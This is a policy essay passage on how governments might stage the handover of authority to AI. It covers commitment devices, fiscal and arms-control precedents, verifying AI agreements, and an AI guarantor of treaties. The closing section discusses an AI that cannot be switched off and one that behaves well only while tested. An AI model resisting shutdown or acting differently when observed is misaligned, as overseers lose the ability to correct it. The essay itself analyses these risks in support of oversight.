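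The rule would also be hard to adopt in a binding form. Ackerman concedes that it has no chance as a formal amendment to the American constitution, and suggests putting much of it into a statute instead. But a majority that can't reach 80 per cent could repeal the statute if the president agreed. Adrian Vermeule's reply is titled *Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule, 2011), and repeal is at least one way the proposal could defeat itself.

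### Keys, locks and defaults

An outside keyholder takes the decision away from the minister. The AI's software might require the veto until a second institution supplied a cryptographic key to remove it. By Schelling's reasoning, this institution should lose something if the stage ends too soon. The operator of a connected grid would be a good candidate, since a blackout could spread across the border, but a retired official with an honorary title would not. Even a well-chosen keyholder may give in because the AI has an excellent record, or because the public would blame the keyholder for every outage during a crisis. If the government can replace the keyholder, it may simply appoint one that will supply the key.

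A time lock lets the minister order a promotion but delays its effect, say by fourteen days, during which the minister can withdraw the order. Banks fit such locks to vaults so that a manager can't open one even at gunpoint. Schelling notes that legislatures also use delay when they require more than one reading of a bill. Delay works against an impulse that passes before the lock opens. It could keep the ministry from promoting the AI because of a three-day storm, but it does nothing about a race that goes on for years or a good record that improves every week. A minister could also file an order every fortnight just in case, so each order would have to expire soon after it became usable. If a few decisions can't wait fourteen days, the schedule has to give the AI narrow authority over them in advance.

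Automatic return puts the AI back at the previous stage on a fixed date, or after a measurable event such as a third wrongful disconnection. The demotion happens unless someone stops it, so no official has to be brave enough to demote a popular system. But the people who count wrongful disconnections have a reason to classify them as something else. The return is also useless if people can no longer do the work the previous stage requires of them.

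Penalties for an override have a similar weakness, because somebody has to collect them. The European Union can fine euro countries for excessive deficits. When Spain and Portugal became liable in 2016, the EU set both fines at zero.

### Keeping people who can take the work back

Keeping enough practised dispatchers doesn't stop anyone from skipping a stage, but it makes the mistake less harmful. With the calm-year numbers, the chance of a serious hidden fault is 2 per cent even after the AI completes the whole stage. The loss from that fault is 1,000 if nobody can take control back quickly and 200 if dispatchers can, so keeping them reduces the expected loss by 16. They are more valuable if the ministry skips the stage, because the chance of a hidden fault is then 5 per cent and they reduce the expected loss by 40.

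The company in the earlier example needed 60 dispatchers to run the grid by hand and lost a fifth of them each year. To stay at 60, it would have to hire 12 a year and train them for a job that the AI normally does. The dispatchers would also need practice at making decisions, not just reviewing the AI's. The ministry could require them to run the grid by hand for a day each month, including in winter, on dates that the company doesn't choose.

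A crisis wouldn't undo this arrangement as easily as it might undo a law, because the dispatchers wouldn't lose their skills overnight. The greater threat is a long period without failures, since the dispatchers' wages appear in the budget every year but the benefit appears only if the AI fails. The ministry could make the AI's licence depend on the drills, so that the AI's authority automatically drops to the previous level if the dispatchers fail two in a row. The company would then lose money by letting the dispatchers go, and would be less able to force a decision on the ministry in the way Kydland and Prescott describe.

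### How well have governments kept such rules?

Governments have tried most of these devices on themselves in economic policy, where the results are easy to measure. Independent central banks have probably worked best. After two decades of high inflation, many countries gave them the job of keeping it low. *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited* lists five countries that adopted inflation targets between 1990 and 1993, including Britain, where inflation had reached nearly 27 per cent in 1975. After the Bank of England gained control of interest rates in 1997, inflation averaged about 2 per cent from 1998 to 2019. It rose to 11.1 per cent in October 2022 and was back at 2 per cent in May 2024.

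Independence can't explain all of this, because British inflation had already fallen a long way by 1997. But theory supports a substantial effect. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, models a central bank that can't commit and finds a large welfare loss compared with inflation targeting.

Britain's arrangement also includes an override much like Lohmann's. The Treasury can give the Bank orders on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, but it must do so openly, and the order lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it. The Treasury didn't use this power in the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic. In Turkey, central bank governors were much easier to dismiss. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, removed three of them between July 2019 and March 2021, and inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022. Rising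 energy prices contributed, but few other countries had inflation nearly that high.

Central banks have two advantages that the grid's keyholder would lack. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so everyone can see whether the bank is doing its job. Investors who expect inflation also demand higher interest at once, which makes them the self-interested enforcers that Schelling was looking for. An insurer that had to pay for blackouts, and could raise its premium when a stage ended early, might similarly enforce the grid's schedule.

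#### The European Union's budget rules

EU rules require governments to keep deficits below 3 per cent of GDP and debts below 60 per cent, or to bring larger debts down. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* measures countries against these two rules and two others, on spending and on deficits adjusted for the state of the economy. From 1998 to 2021, governments complied in just over half of all cases. Countries with very high debts, which most needed the rules, complied about a third of the time, compared with about two-thirds for countries with low debts.

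Enforcement was weak from early on. In November 2003, EU finance ministers refused to take the next enforcement step against France and Germany, which had both broken the deficit rule. Halac and Yared (2014) contrast this informal abandonment of the rule with a formal escape clause. Later rules allowed a margin of error of half a per cent of GDP, and the countries that broke them came to overshoot by about that much on average. Similarly, a ministry that lets stages in a handover to AI end up to a month early should probably expect them to end about a month early.

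The EU suspended its fiscal rules in 2020 because of the pandemic and kept them suspended through 2023, by then because of the war in Ukraine. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tracks the use of escape clauses around the world. An average of 1.6 countries a year had one active in the 2010s, compared with 52 in 2020, 48 in 2021, 38 in 2022, 36 in 2023 and 10 in 2024. The clauses let governments respond to a real emergency, and most of the suspensions ended. But more than two-thirds of countries also revised their rules in those years, so many returned to a different rule from the one they had suspended.

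Governments often broke their fiscal rules even without an emergency. The IMF's *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that about 60 per cent of advanced economies broke their debt rules between 2014 and 2019, and 20 per cent broke their deficit limits. It also warns that extending an escape clause beyond the original shock damages the credibility of the rules.

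Automatic correction, the budget version of returning to an earlier stage, has a somewhat better record. About 40 per cent of countries with budget rules now have a procedure for what happens after a breach, up from 4 per cent in 2000. Alonso and colleagues cite a study in which countries that specified the correction in advance paid about 0.3 percentage points less to borrow than a comparison group after six months, and 0.75 points less after a year. In *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules*, Larch, Jankovics and Busse studied the 22 countries that signed a 2012 agreement on automatic corrections. Countries with better-designed mechanisms complied more, but so did those with more efficient governments, which may be better at both designing rules and following them.

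#### Germany's debt brake

Germany put a limit on government borrowing into its constitution in 2009. The limit, known as the debt brake, caps the federal deficit, adjusted for the state of the economy, at 0.35 per cent of GDP. A majority of all members of the Bundestag can suspend it in an emergency, but they must adopt a plan to repay the extra debt. The federal government stayed within the limit every year from 2011 to 2019, and public debt fell from about 80 per cent of GDP to about 60. Critics say that keeping to the rule led governments to neglect bridges and railways.

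The Bundestag suspended the borrowing limit for 2020, 2021 and 2022. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court enforced the limit by stopping the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. But the ruling forced the government to suspend the limit for 2023 too, after most of the year had passed.

In March 2025, parliament amended the debt brake to exempt defence and some other security spending above 1 per cent of GDP, and to allow a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure. Friedrich Merz, the incoming chancellor, had campaigned on keeping the brake. The amendment needed two-thirds of the Bundestag, and the AfD and the Left would together have enough seats to block it in the newly elected chamber. Merz's party and its allies therefore passed it in the old Bundestag, a week before the new one met.

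Supporters could fairly call this a grave crisis, with a war in Europe and growing doubt about American protection. The two-thirds requirement did force a concession, since Merz needed the Greens and had to promise €100 billion for climate measures. But the defence exemption has no upper limit or end date. After nine ordinary years, the entrenched rule was permanently weakened by a vote timed to avoid the people most likely to oppose the change.

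Other European governments now have their own temporary exemption for defence. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board recommends fiscal restraint for euro area* quotes the board's chair, Pieter Hasekamp, warning that the exemption "must not become a back door for broader fiscal loosening".

#### The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law

In 1985, Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set annual limits on the federal deficit that fell to zero in 1991. It required automatic spending cuts if the forecast deficit exceeded a year's limit by more than $10 billion. Two years later, Congress relaxed the limits and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

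| Fiscal year | Original limit | Limit after 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The government exceeded the law's deficit limit every year. The law may still have done some good, because the deficit fell from about 5 per cent of GDP in 1985 to under 3 per cent in 1989. But the limit applied to forecast deficits instead of actual ones, which rewarded optimism, and officials moved a military payday into a different fiscal year to improve the figures.

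Congress first let the Comptroller General decide the size of the cuts, but he wasn't really an outsider, because he ran Congress's own audit office. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do this, because Congress had the power to remove him and the task belonged to the executive. The 1987 version of the law gave the job to the White House budget office, which had its own reasons to prefer optimistic forecasts.

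In the autumn of 1990, the law required more than $80 billion of automatic cuts, and Congress replaced the law. Any penalty is limited by how easily people can change the rule that imposes it. Suppose a minister would lose 25 units by overriding the schedule but only 15 by changing the rule. If skipping a stage looks worth 18, the minister has a reason to change the rule and skip it. Making the penalty harsher doesn't help unless the rule also becomes harder to change.

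### Does an early schedule lock in ignorance?

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings limits also illustrate the best argument against fixing a schedule early. In 1985, Congress did not foresee the recession and expensive rescue of failed savings banks that it would face in 1991. An energy ministry that fixes five stages today knows much less about the AI than it will in three years. Karnofsky made the same complaint about Anthropic's old security targets. The ministry could be left following a schedule that no longer makes sense if better tests reveal in six weeks what the schedule allows a year to find, or if the AI turns out to have a kind of fault that nobody planned for.

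The objection also has a democratic version. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, considers why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people living now. Voters who elect a government to speed up the handover could reasonably ask why an earlier, more cautious parliament should be able to stop them.

A schedule can meet much of this objection by fixing the procedure and leaving the dates open. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can set out in advance how policymakers must respond to different circumstances, so it need not require the same action in all of them. For the grid, the law might end the veto stage only after the AI has worked through a winter, dispatchers have caught a stated share of planted faults, and outside engineers have published their findings.

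American budget law moved in this direction in 1990, when Congress stopped promising a particular deficit. It instead capped the spending it voted on each year and required new tax cuts or benefits to be offset elsewhere in the budget. The deficit had become a surplus by 1998, though much of the improvement came from a booming economy. The surplus then weakened the rule. Congress could exceed the caps for emergencies, and for the year 2000 it classed about $4.5 billion for the census as emergency spending, although the constitution has required a census every ten years since 1790. An open procedure can be as easy to escape as a fixed date if the law doesn't define an emergency.

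The EU's 2024 reform, a more recent trial, replaced some uniform requirements with a separate spending path for each country. EU IFIs, the network of the EU's independent budget watchdogs, reports that just over a quarter of the watchdogs think their country is likely to fully meet its 2026 target. The evidence is early, and defence spending makes these years unusual, but it suggests that tailoring a rule to each country doesn't make governments keep it.

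Changing a rule can also leave a period when nobody enforces either version. According to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase*, the board thought the European Commission had relaxed its supervision in 2024, during the move to the new fiscal rules. The ministry could reduce this risk by keeping each old test in force until its replacement is ready. It could also delay any change to a test by six months, or apply it only to the next stage, so that a minister couldn't weaken a test the AI was about to fail.

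Open dates also make it impossible to say when a stage is late. A ministry that feared blame for a bad promotion could keep asking for more evidence while the delay hurt customers. The law could therefore set a deadline for the ministry's decision, leave the outcome up to the ministry, and require it to publish its reasons either way.

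## Can rivals bind one another to a schedule?

A penalty or a keyholder restrains only the ministry that adopts it, so a ministry with a rival has good reason not to adopt one. The two ministries could instead promise each other that they will finish the veto stage. But no court or parliament has authority over both countries, so they would have to enforce the promise themselves.

With the original payoffs, the ministries could hold each other to the schedule without fines. A ministry that cheats undetected gets 0 instead of −12, but if its rival finds out in time, the rival will skip too and both will end at −30. Cheating is therefore the better choice only if the rival has less than a 40 per cent chance of finding out in time.

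This works only if each ministry can detect a breach by the other before the cheater wins the contracts. The response must also harm the cheater enough to deter it, and a ministry with no tested AI ready to promote can't credibly threaten to match its rival.

The time available to detect cheating and respond may shrink as an agreement ages. In the earlier model of two countries that freeze their AI, after two years of the freeze a follower that cheats needs less than six months to catch up. If inspectors need four months to be sure of a breach and the leader needs three more to respond, the agreement is safe for the first year but not by the end of the second.

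### Two attempts to stop nuclear tests

The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, just after finishing a test series and just before the United States began a large one, so Washington gave it little credit. That autumn, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. After two last Soviet explosions in early November, all three stopped testing without signing an agreement. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first.

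The moratorium lasted almost three years. On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and two days later it exploded a bomb. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever. Soviet engineers had evidently been preparing while the diplomats were still talking. The Americans tested underground within about two weeks, but didn't resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. The month before, John F. Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

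An atmospheric test is easy to detect, so each country could see whether the others were keeping the promise. Preparations for testing were much harder to see, and they gave the Soviet Union its head start. A ministry could likewise keep its veto in force, as promised, while its engineers prepare to remove it nationwide in one night.

In August 1963, the same three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None of the three has carried out such a test since. The negotiators left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on them. Seismologists couldn't always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, but the Soviets offered at most three.

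The treaty also required little of its signatories, which is largely why it held. They went on to conduct hundreds of underground tests, and the ban spared their own citizens the fallout. The United States stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests, so the Soviet Union would have gained a shorter lead by breaking the treaty than it did in 1961. An agreement between the two ministries might also last longest if it covered only steps that each could see the other take, but much of the handover could then continue unobserved.

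The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an activity that is much harder to see, because from the outside a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. The treaty had no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

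### The right to leave

The test ban treaty lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Many other arms treaties have a similar clause. Each country judges for itself whether the condition is met, so in practice the clause lets it leave after a delay.

The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences since 1972. The treaty had worked fairly well before the withdrawal. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet Union denied a breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. A radar that size takes years to build, so the Americans had plenty of time to object before it could be useful.

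On 13 December 2001, George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He said that the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states, which weren't parties to the treaty. Russia had complied, so better inspections wouldn't have saved the treaty. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, but Russia was too weak to do much in response. It abandoned START II, another arms treaty, which had never taken effect. In 2018, Putin presented new nuclear weapons and traced them to the American withdrawal, but a response that comes sixteen years later does little to deter a country from leaving a treaty.

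North Korea used the withdrawal clause in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. It had first given notice in 1993, but suspended that notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 2003, it argued that it therefore needed to wait only one more day.

Governments probably wouldn't sign without a way out, and an open exit is better than secret cheating. But notice is useful only if it gives the other side enough time to respond. Six months' notice was enough for missile defences, which take years to build, but a ministry can skip a stage with a signature. The ministries could agree on three months' notice and require the one leaving to keep its veto and its inspectors until the last day. Its neighbour could use the time to help with whatever emergency had prompted the exit, or to get its own AI ready.

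### What could inspectors check?

| What the agreement limits | Traces it leaves | A way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Building large data centres | Construction, power lines and cooling equipment | Use many small sites |
| Training a more capable model | Heavy use of thousands of chips, often for weeks | Use undeclared chips |
| Using a model to improve its successor | Records on chips that also do ordinary work | Label research as customer work |
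| Letting an AI act without confirmation | Control software and instruction logs | Add a second, hidden control route |
| Relying on AI advice | Very few | None needed |

Most research on verification concerns training. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the recorded training could have produced the snapshots. Inspectors would also track chip sales to prevent anyone from building up a secret supply.

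Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run uses 2 per cent of a country's chips, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those. But this works only if inspectors can sample from all the country's chips, and a cheater would presumably use chips it hadn't declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent methods for checking whether countries follow rules on large-scale AI. They include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think these methods could eventually let governments verify compliance without revealing all their secrets, but caution that nobody has yet built many of the technologies or seriously tried to defeat them.

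Better training methods also make a limit on computing power less useful over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 16,000 chips to train today would take 2,000 in two years. The parties to an agreement would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under inspection.

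A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes is harder to verify, because inspectors have to know what people use a model for. A company may use the same chips to answer a customer's question and then to help design the next model. Evaluators who work inside the company could probably tell these uses apart. But few American companies would give the same access to inspectors from Beijing, who might learn how to copy the model.

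A handover of authority is in some ways easier to check. A visiting engineer could examine the grid's control software to see whether a veto exists. The neighbouring ministry could then test whether dispatchers use it by planting faulty instructions, with safeguards to stop them from reaching the network. Suppose attentive dispatchers would catch 80 per cent of the faults and inattentive ones 13.6 per cent, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. If the ministry planted ten faults and required dispatchers to catch at least five, the test would give the wrong result for either group less than 1 per cent of the time.

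This test would be better evidence than a signed declaration, but it would have to be a surprise to the dispatchers, or they'll pay attention only on that day. The visitors would also learn how to black out the country. Rival armies almost certainly wouldn't accept that, though friendly neighbours might.

Reliance on AI advice is the hardest to check. If a president approves whatever an AI-written briefing recommends, her signature looks the same as if she had considered the decision for a week. Inspectors could ask to see how often she rejects the recommendations, but no government would show a rival its leader's briefings. An agreement that humans must make the important decisions is therefore hard to verify, more like the Biological Weapons Convention than the test ban. Governments may still want to sign one, but they shouldn't treat a rival's signature as evidence that the rival is delaying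 the handover of those decisions to AI.

### What governments agreed in 2026

None of the recent agreements contains a schedule. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord recommends that each company monitor its own models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and give a committee of independent directors oversight of the whole system.

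The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the accord mentions that laws might follow, and Amodei called it only "a start". Outside auditors could help companies keep to a mutual schedule if each company could see the others' results. But the accord, as both articles describe it, doesn't require anyone to delay a model, and no Chinese company signed it.

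A few days earlier, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this agreement seventh of eight. The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

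These texts commit the two governments to talk and to set up the channel. They don't define an incident or specify who must report one, or how quickly. Even so, the channel could help preserve a future agreement. Suppose an honest country has a 10 per cent chance each year of doing something that looks like cheating. If its rival abandons the agreement whenever that happens, the agreement has about a 41 per cent chance of ending within five years even though the country never cheated. A phone call could prevent some of those mistakes if the caller has evidence to offer.

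Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. They seem to have wanted different things, since Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Bessent's account of an understanding on military decisions is more specific, but neither government has published terms that the other could enforce.

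In the week of the summit, the United States also tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent told CNBC that competition wouldn't affect the military understanding, according to AsiaOne. That may be true of a promise that requires little of either government. But competition would affect an agreement to slow down, because each government would wonder whether the other was using the delay to get ahead.

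Britain wants to go further. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four parts:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
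- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact doesn't bind anyone yet, because it is still a proposal. Even if every G20 member endorsed it in a declaration, it would be a political statement, not a treaty. The provisions on incidents and independent checks could lead to rules that inspectors can verify. The promise that people will be able to step in is more difficult, because it depends on science that doesn't exist yet. Britain's own AI Security Institute says there is no reliable proof that today's safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

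Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes American reservations and a very tight timetable. Britain could start with a smaller group of willing countries, which might at least develop and test inspection methods, but this wouldn't remove the pressure on the United States and China, which are racing each other.

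### Is a lead over China enough?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project agree that frontier AI development should slow down but disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and he rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants democratic governments to set the pace of development in their own countries, and he wants the United States to try to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls.

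Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, takes this to mean that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though he notes that Amodei never says so explicitly. The group estimates that many years are needed, far longer than the American lead. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

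If the leading side slows down alone, the extra time it gains for safety before its rival catches up equals its lead, however it spreads the slowdown. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and slow to half speed while China continues at full speed. China draws level after 18 months, during which the Americans have done nine months' work, so they have gained nine extra months for safety. If they stop completely, China draws level after nine months, and they have again gained nine.

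Export controls might extend this time by slowing China, and if American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies that learn from them would have less to learn. But these effects would have to be very large to turn nine months into many years. As Lifland understands it, Amodei's position therefore depends on the remaining safety problems being solvable in roughly the time the lead provides. Nobody knows whether they are. The AI Futures Project can't demonstrate that they will take many years either, but it is right that a country shouldn't plan on the shorter estimate if it wants high confidence.

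Talks on a slowdown could take a long time. Almost five years passed between the opening of the Geneva talks and the partial nuclear test ban, and the complete ban, opened for signature in 1996, still hasn't come into force. If governments wait until they are sure they need a long slowdown, they may have too little time to arrange one. This is a reason to start negotiating now even on Amodei's view, and he supports coordination.

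Whether the United States should pause AI research first is harder to decide. In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the country wouldn't be the first to resume atmospheric nuclear tests, and eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The announcement probably helped, but Kennedy gave up little by making it, since the United States had finished a large series of tests the previous autumn. A pause in AI research would be a much more convincing signal because the United States would give up part of its lead. For the same reason, the pause would do much more harm if China ignored it.

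The AI Futures Project favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, while Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. His rule targets the danger more directly, and a cap might stop harmless work. But a cap is easier for rivals to verify, because inspectors can count chips, whereas rivals could disagree about whether safeguards are adequate.

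### Could AIs guarantee the agreement?

Kokotajlo has suggested that rival governments could put AIs in charge of enforcing their promises to each other. The United States and China, for example, might want to promise to respect each other's sovereignty permanently, because otherwise they could be stuck in an arms race involving robots and weapons of mass destruction. But neither can trust the other's future leaders to keep that promise. AIs could enforce it if people could train them to keep their word and had good reason to think that the training had worked.

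To guarantee the agreement, the AI would need enough power to stop a government that wanted to break it. The government would also have to be unable to switch the AI off or retrain it, since a leader who wanted to cheat would do that first. Appointing an AI with that much power is already a trust handoff. The ministries can't use such an AI to make each other finish the probationary stages, because they would have to trust it before completing the stages meant to test whether they should.

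The requirement that nobody can switch off the AI guarantor also conflicts with most plans for keeping AI safe. Greenblatt wants people to remain able to correct an AI even after they defer to it, and Burnham wants them to be able to step in. If Washington alone can correct the guarantor, Beijing has no reason to rely on it. Corrections could require both governments' consent, but then either government could block the repair of a dangerous fault, perhaps because the fault favoured its side.

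The United States and China would also have to agree on who trains the AI that serves as guarantor. Each would suspect a model trained by the other of hidden loyalties. They could choose the training data together and monitor the whole training run, which would make deliberate tampering harder. But they might still unknowingly produce an AI that behaves well only while people are testing it.

An AI could do a smaller job much sooner. Two governments could have it examine secret records inside a sealed computer and report only whether they are complying with the agreement, then erase the AI. American and Russian scientists developed similar devices in the 1990s to confirm facts about a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. A wrong answer could be serious, since one side might cheat unnoticed or be falsely accused, but the AI would not control any weapons or power stations. The governments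 could also first test its accuracy on records whose contents both already know.
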